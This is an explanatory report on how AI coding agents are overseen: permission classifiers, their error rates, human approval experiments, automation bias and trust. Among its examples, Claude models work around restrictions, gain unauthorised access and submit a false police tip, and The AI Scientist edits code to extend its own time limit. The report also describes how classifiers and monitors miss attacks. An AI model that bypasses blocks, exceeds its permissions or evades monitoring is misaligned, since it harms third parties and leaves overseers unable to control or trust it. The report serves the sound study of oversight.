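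When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The run then continues, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If a script started the run and nobody is there to ask, the program stops. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

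Anthropic chose a stricter response for its own test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The stricter response suits attempted escapes because they are rare and someone should look at them straight away, whereas a blocked command in ordinary coding is often a false alarm and is easy to retry.

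### Error rates and what each test contained

A gate's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it approves, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%, mostly because the tests contained very different actions. Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), and Yang and colleagues later reused its 128 tasks.

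| Test of auto mode | What the test set contained | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 253 actions from 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% overall, 70.3% for actions the classifier judged | 31.9% |
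| Apollo Research for Anthropic, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% before changes, 7% after | Not given |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 76 Claude Code actions from the same 128 tasks | 54% | 37% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". But it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

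If an agent attempts four such actions in a month, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one goes through is 1 − 0.83<sup>4</sup>, or about 53%. Anthropic could lower the miss rate by relying on the first stage alone, which missed 6.6% of the same 52 actions. But the first stage alone also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

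Ji and colleagues wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets, or the possible damage, were not. They attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to this difference in workload and don't see the two results as contradictory. Their explanation is fair, but it offers little reassurance to organisations whose staff write vague instructions. In the November test, none of the three products' checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's checker missed 93% of out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Each checker judged its own agent's proposals, so these figures can't be used to rank the products.

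The August retest came from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The fall from 12% to 7% covers both these withheld attacks and the shared ones that Anthropic had just worked on. On the withheld attacks alone, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These results show progress against deliberate attacks, but Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic.

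The August post also reports a comparison in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers, and a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The second result is weak evidence that the gate works, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

### Cursor's reviewer and predicted permissions

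Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, gives its checker access to more information than Claude Code's classifier has. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a small model that reviews actions not already covered by a standing permission or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). The model can open project files before it decides, because a command that runs a script may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the script contains. This access also exposes the model to more text that an outsider could have written.

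Gomes and McPeak tuned the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about twelve hours of their own developers' sessions, plus synthetic cases of serious harm. They also ran the same case repeatedly. When the reviewer's decisions were split, such as six to allow an action and four to block it, they took the policy to be unclear and tightened it. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it receives, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

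These numbers measure how often the reviewer blocks actions. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, and a low block rate could equally come from a reviewer that approves too much. Cursor's 4% is also not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Cursor counts every block and Anthropic counts only mistaken ones.

Wu and colleagues tried to predict what the user would answer if asked. They showed 205 participants invented situations in which a personal assistant might share their data, such as health or financial details, and recorded what each person would allow. Their model combines a participant's own earlier decisions with those of similar people. Its accuracy was 85.1%, and 94.4% when it could leave the less certain cases undecided. With no history of the person's decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries added 10.8 percentage points.

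An accuracy of 85% means about one wrong decision in seven, which is a lot for medical records but perhaps tolerable for an airline seat preference. The study covers only data sharing in imagined situations, so it provides little evidence on whether a model could predict approval of payments or deletions. Participants also often granted too much or too little, and a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce those mistakes. Predicting approval also differs from auto mode, which looks for something the user actually said. A model could predict from forty approved refunds that a manager would probably approve the next one, even though the manager has not yet done so.

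### Working around restrictions on real websites

When a gate blocks an action but lets the run continue, how well it works depends partly on how the agent responds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models acted on real systems in ways nobody intended. It lists four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

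Most of the behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). These cases don't measure how often models stop to ask, but they show why an instruction to respect a block may not be enough. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

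On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to the Philadelphia police. It was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form as if it were a person who might know something about a case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

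Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. Anthropic shut down the process responsible and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training.

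The false tip differs from the cases of persistence because the model did not have to get around a rule. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A second model might have objected to lying to the police on general grounds, but one that only compared the action with the written prohibitions would have had little reason to block it.

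### Whether a second model is an independent check

Two checks protect better than one only to the extent that they fail in different cases. The chance that a wrong action goes through is

P(wrong action runs) = P(agent proposes it) × P(checker approves it | agent proposed it).

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a wrong payment in one case out of 100, and the checker approves 10% of wrong payments in a general test. If the two models' errors are unrelated, one wrong payment goes out per 1,000 cases. If the agent mostly makes mistakes that the checker also fails to recognise, the checker might approve 80% of them, and eight would go out. The shop can't tell from the general test which of these is true, so it has to test the checker on mistakes that its own agent makes.

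Yang and colleagues had a second model check an agent's proposed actions, and found that both models usually lacked the same information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their recordings, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to certain tickets, but the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. Nobody had told the agent or the checker about that limit. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved.

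It is reasonable to count that as the checker's error, because users routinely leave out such rules and a human colleague would often know them or ask. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. False blocks also fell. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions may not be.

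Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same company helped much less. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

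These results don't settle how much shared training matters. Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker, while Claude Code and Codex each paired two models from one company, but the rates don't track how closely the paired models were related. Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge a common set of actions from all three agents. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%, so the choice of model matters a lot. But no model separated permitted from forbidden actions well without the missing rule. The best missed 29% and wrongly blocked 30%. A checker from another company would therefore not have closed this gap. It might still catch mistakes that come from one company's training data or methods, which this test wasn't designed to find.

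Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the checker, which removes one source of shared error because the checker can't adopt the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and tool results. Yang and colleagues found that tool results helped once the request stated the rules, cutting the average miss rate across models from 9% to 2%. The two findings are compatible because the tests differed and Anthropic also included the agent's messages. A designer could give the checker selected facts, such as who owns a file, without the agent's account of them. Anthropic took a step in this direction in August by giving the classifier more information about the code it protects.

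Anthropic also uses Claude to examine records of Claude's behaviour. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by having an agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth case. Staff noticed the gap while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in a broader scan, which found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

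The search never examined the overlooked transcripts, so they are not evidence that Claude is lenient towards Claude. They do show the value of a check with a different starting point, in this case the need to hand files to an outsider. Finding four known cases again is reassuring about incidents of that kind, but less so about kinds that neither the reviewing model nor the people instructing it would recognise as a problem.

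The shop's easiest improvement is probably to write down the rules that staff take for granted, such as one refund per item, and give them to both models. A checker from another company would help catch some of the remaining errors. Checking the amount of a payment doesn't require a second model, because a line of code can compare it with the price in the order record.

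## Human oversight: approving, watching and interrupting

Someone at the shop can oversee the refund agent by approving each payment before it leaves, by watching the run and interrupting it, or by reviewing payments afterwards. If the agent needs approval, no money moves until a support worker approves the payment. If a worker only watches, the money moves unless the worker interrupts in time. Reviewing payments afterwards can't stop a bad payment, but it can prevent similar ones.

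*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person in any of these roles needs in order to reduce risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it out, which a very tired or bored person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, because someone who doesn't care about wrong refunds won't stop them. On this account, oversight is effective if and only if the person has all four to the degree the situation demands.

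Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. If the shop gives a worker an approve button but no view of the order record, that worker isn't responsible for the refunds, whatever the job title. People seem to feel this themselves. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one.

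### What each form of oversight requires

| | Approving a refund | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The email, the order record and the policy | A few signs of trouble, such as a jump in refunds per hour | A record of what the agent read and did |
| Time | Minutes per request | Enough between the first sign and the payment | Hours, ideally while the shop can still cancel the payment |
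| Skill | Judging a claim under the policy | Recognising an abnormal run | Reconstructing a run and finding bad reasons behind good results |
| Authority | To refuse a refund | To halt the pipeline | To reopen cases and change the rules |

Approvers usually run short of time. A worker who handles 300 refunds in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If it takes three minutes to read the email, open the order and look at the photograph, the worker can fully check only 160 of them. By assigning 300, the shop has in effect decided that the other 140 won't be fully checked.

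Formal authority can also be hard to use. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output through if they doubt they can justify the override. A worker whose manager counts closed tickets has a similar reason not to reject an output.

A person who is watching needs a control that works and some idea of when to use it. Knight Capital's staff had the control but did not know when to use it. The control can also fail. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recounts a test of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. If an agent can rewrite a limit, the person who set it has very little causal power.

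Passi and Singh think that builders of agents put too much effort into pause buttons and approval prompts, and too little into helping users understand what the agent is doing. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. A scrolling log of tool calls is also easy to display, but it doesn't help users notice that the agent has retained false information from one of those calls. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that users can act on.

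Their example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to classify a fruit fly's leg as planted or moving in each frame of a video. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a plot of the positions of two leg tips, which takes seconds to read. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong.

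It doesn't catch everything, though. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors, and the lines still alternate.

Another of the laboratory's cases shows that review afterwards has to cover the agent's steps as well as its answer. The agent had to compare the flies' average speed with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they traced the agent's steps, and judged the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

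Such tracing takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their answer would mean reading a 7,230-word log, which takes about half an hour.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Developers who use agents every week seem to spend little time watching them run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of these developers in July and August 2025. They did much of their oversight before the run, by setting limits on the agent and drafting a plan with it. Once the agent started, most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.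 Correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers put more effort into reviewing the finished code, and used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the agent had sometimes written the tests.
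- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". They had the time, the authority and apparently the right intentions, but didn't know Go well enough to recognise a subtle mistake.

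Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because developers faced more information than anyone could process. That defence is reasonable for prototypes, where several developers knowingly let agents run with little oversight, but less convincing for code that other systems depend on. One participant who worked on such code insisted on approving every line. Twelve of the 17 participants and all three researchers worked at Microsoft, and the participants' tasks were small. People who leave agents running for hours may have to watch more, or may know less about what happened.

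### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest direct test of approval comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did not run that command.

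The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
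| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of the 116 that it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Having a tester review the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

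The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous commands at random points.

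The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a company's live database. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often either side refused safe commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The test also used only clearly dangerous commands, which the classifier catches far more reliably than it catches the ambiguous actions in the independent tests.

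Even so, the setting would need to have had a very large effect for 13.6% to be reassuring. The experiment is strong evidence that people answering a long series of approval prompts miss most of the obvious dangers among them.

Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they clearly engage with some of what they are asked to approve. But by Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point skipped all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

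Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, all from May and June 2026 and flagged for review by its safety systems. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

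These percentages describe only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6.3 of every 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 7.2 in auto mode, making auto mode's rate the higher one. The true flagging rates could just as well widen the original gap. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison agrees with the experiment but adds little evidence.

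For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves. This is consistent with its results, because an engineer who checks three important changes a week has a very different task from a tester responding to the fiftieth prompt.

### Why people miss errors

Reviewers get used to approving because approving is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for what happens when people pay less attention to a reliable system and nothing bad follows. Paying less attention can even be reasonable from the reviewer's position. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong and a proper check takes three minutes, the shop pays for 50 hours of checking to find one error, which can lose it at most €100 under its cap.

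Rare errors are also hard to notice even for someone who is trying. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the operators of industrial plants and aircraft, draws on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit applies to watching a display, whereas an approval prompt requires a response, but the testers' results suggest that a click can become as automatic as an entry in a log.

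Skill declines as well. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who only monitor a process lose the ability to run it, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Automated plants of the time relied on staff who had once controlled them by hand, and the next generation would not have that experience. The shop's current workers have decided thousands of refunds, but someone who joins next year may never decide one and will have less sense of what a strange claim looks like. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already found code harder to check because they hadn't written it.

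Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes those decisions better than people do. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed the same problems and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Bainbridge's argument is weaker where checking is easier than deciding. For example, a worker can see that a €100 refund for a €60 lamp is wrong without being better than the model at reading emails.

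### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow advice that other evidence contradicts. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes London police who judged live facial recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. People also err by relying on a system too little. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased the number held in jail.

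The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both tendencies in a large experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people add numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan, then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality among other facts, favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

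Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

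The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Those working alone had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, but the generic model turned it into a preference for men and produced discrimination against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in the Commission's summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Yet the professionals often went against the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

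The more important finding for oversight is that the professionals didn't separate good advice from bad, even with a warning. Someone who disagrees with a model nearly half the time may look independent without correcting its errors. An organization worried about a 97% approval rate would gain nothing by telling its workers to refuse more often. Only a few euros per person were at stake in the experiment, and real hiring decisions draw on more than six facts about each applicant, but the participants did this kind of work for a living.

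### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise flawed systems

If people often fail at oversight, a rule that requires it may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green makes this argument about government algorithms, such as those that advise judges or welfare offices. By human oversight, Green means a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. The argument runs roughly as follows:

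1. Governments permit controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions. Of 41 policy documents that Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input.
2. People can't reliably provide this oversight. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more.
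3. The condition therefore doesn't remove the errors and biases that led governments to impose it.
4. It still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that should have faced more scrutiny.
5. When an algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the person who operated it, and the leaders and vendors who chose it escape.

Green concludes that oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems and weaken accountability for them.

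A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court illustrates the fourth premise. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score must change some sentences to improve sentencing, so one that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless.

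For the fifth premise, Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, which nobody can check when the decision is due. A refund is easier to check because the order record contains the price. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even though it was in front of them, so making an answer easy to check does not ensure that reviewers will catch an error.

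The fourth premise is plausible but less well supported. Green shows that courts and agencies defend algorithms by pointing to human oversight, but does not show that they would have rejected the algorithms without it. Some might have used them with no person involved. The fifth premise also has support outside government. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

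Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions, but proposes that an agency first show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, using experiments with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. The proposal bears directly on laws that now require human oversight of some AI systems.

### Reviewing plans, grouping decisions and planting errors

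Most of the evidence for Green's second premise comes from people who judge recommendations one after another with the machine's answer already in view, and designers can change both of those conditions.

They can ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rate doesn't show that they notice dangers. Approving a plan also helps only if the agent follows it, which the developers in the interviews assumed without checking. If the shop's manager approves a plan to refund €60, software should compare the payment with the plan before any money moves.

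They can also group decisions so that a person sees fewer of them. Suppose code pays 280 of the day's 300 refunds because the claims are small, first-time and match the order record. The worker can then give the other 20 three minutes each and finish in an hour. The evidence for this is indirect. Sterz and colleagues argue that preselecting outputs for review can improve a reviewer's knowledge of each one. They also cite work in which accuracy on certain tasks improved when a machine narrowed the options to a small set and a person chose only if more than one remained. Putting 20 refunds on one screen with a single approve button would save clicks but probably make the checking worse. Whoever writes the filter also gains control over the decisions that the worker no longer sees.

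Reviewers can decide a case before they see the machine's answer. The worker would enter an amount for the lamp before the screen showed the model's €60. Green counts this among the promising methods, and Sterz and colleagues report that it partly counters the influence of the machine's suggestion, though people like such systems less. The method takes about as long as deciding the case without a model, so it makes sense only for a small number of cases. It would also keep the workers in practice.

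The shop can test whether any of these changes work by planting invented refund requests, such as €100 for a €60 lamp or a second refund for the same item, and counting how many the worker refuses. Anthropic's experiment is a model for this, since the false command could do no damage. The shop would need a fair number of planted errors, because a worker who catches 20 out of 20 could still have a true detection rate as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. It should also include errors that are hard to spot and count how many good refunds the worker refuses.

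This method could make workers distrust the agent. For the same reason, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert. The shop can reduce this risk by telling workers that some requests are tests and identifying each test as soon as they answer it, so that nobody blames the agent for it. This also lets the tests serve as practice. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter system errors in training become better at finding them later, although Green notes that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

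If the worker catches few of the planted errors, the shop knows that its approval step offers little protection and can stop citing it as a safeguard. If the worker catches most of them, Green's second premise is false for this task and this worker. Either result would be the kind of evidence Green wants before anyone relies on human oversight.

A good result would still leave open who is to blame when something goes wrong and whether the system should exist. Green argues that even perfect oversight can't repair an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, and could make the algorithm harder to oppose. If a shop's policy were to stall honest customers, a reviewer who caught every departure from that policy would only make the stalling more thorough.

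## Trust: how much people hand over, and whether it is warranted

Trust in an automated system is a person's willingness to rely on it when a mistake would harm them. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does the job. A shop manager can trust a refund agent more or less than it deserves.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, which trust guides but doesn't fully determine. A support worker with 96 seconds per refund may approve a payment without trusting the agent, because there is no time to do anything else. Approval rates and counts of unattended runs measure reliance, so they are only indirect evidence of trust.

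### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. As an example of overtrust, they describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Operators at some paper mills showed undertrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

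Suppose the refund agent correctly decides 99 of 100 ordinary damage claims, but only 80 of 100 claims that ask for an exception, such as the one from the customer who had been in hospital. A manager would trust the agent too much by letting it settle exceptions alone, and too little by paying staff to redo every ordinary claim when only about one in 100 is wrong.

If one claim in five asks for an exception, the agent is right about 95% of the time overall. A manager who expects it to be right 95% of the time on every claim is right about the average but wrong about both kinds of claim. That trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means that trust reflects what each part or function of a system can do. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor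 in a manager who feels equally comfortable with an agent that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time.

### Anthropic's study of autonomy in use

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported how much people hand over to agents in real work. It used whole sessions from Claude Code and 998,481 separate tool calls from software that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

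People with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

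In the customers' software, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Anthropic counts these stops as a kind of oversight but concedes that some may be unnecessary or badly timed. They also depend on the model detecting a problem, so an agent that accepts the doctored email about a €100 refund has no reason to ask about it.

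Only 0.8% of the tool calls, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Irreversible actions could still be common across runs, because a run of 125 calls that ends in one irreversible payment also has a rate of 0.8%. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit and re-edit files.

Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In the checks they could do, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 87% and 67% are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in the data, although customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. All the figures come from one company's models.

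### Later figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). In typical sessions, Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert. When sessions ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success.

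"Expert" here means someone who knows the subject, regardless of how long they have used Claude Code. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and judged success from the same transcripts, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

The 70% may also overstate how much people decide. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent on a policy question. For each of several decisions with two defensible answers, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when justifying their choices. A transcript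 would show many of these choices as the analyst's, even though a different coin flip would usually have changed them.

Direct measures show that users have delegated more since February. Anthropic reported in its August post that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June started with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

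Auto mode started becoming the default on 14 August, which makes the February comparison hard to repeat. In February, people who gave up manual approval had chosen to do so, but someone who starts today without approval prompts may never have opened the settings.

### Skilled monitoring or habit

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for when to step in. The same figures could also come from users who have become used to not checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That doesn't show which explanation is right, because most turns are short and many need no correction.

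The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is the main evidence for skilled monitoring, but it has other possible causes:

- Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, while someone on auto-approval has to interrupt. The number of corrections may not have changed.
- Experienced users may give the agent more to do per turn. If a new user's turn has five actions and an experienced user's has ten, the two rates come to 1 and 0.9 interruptions per 100 actions.
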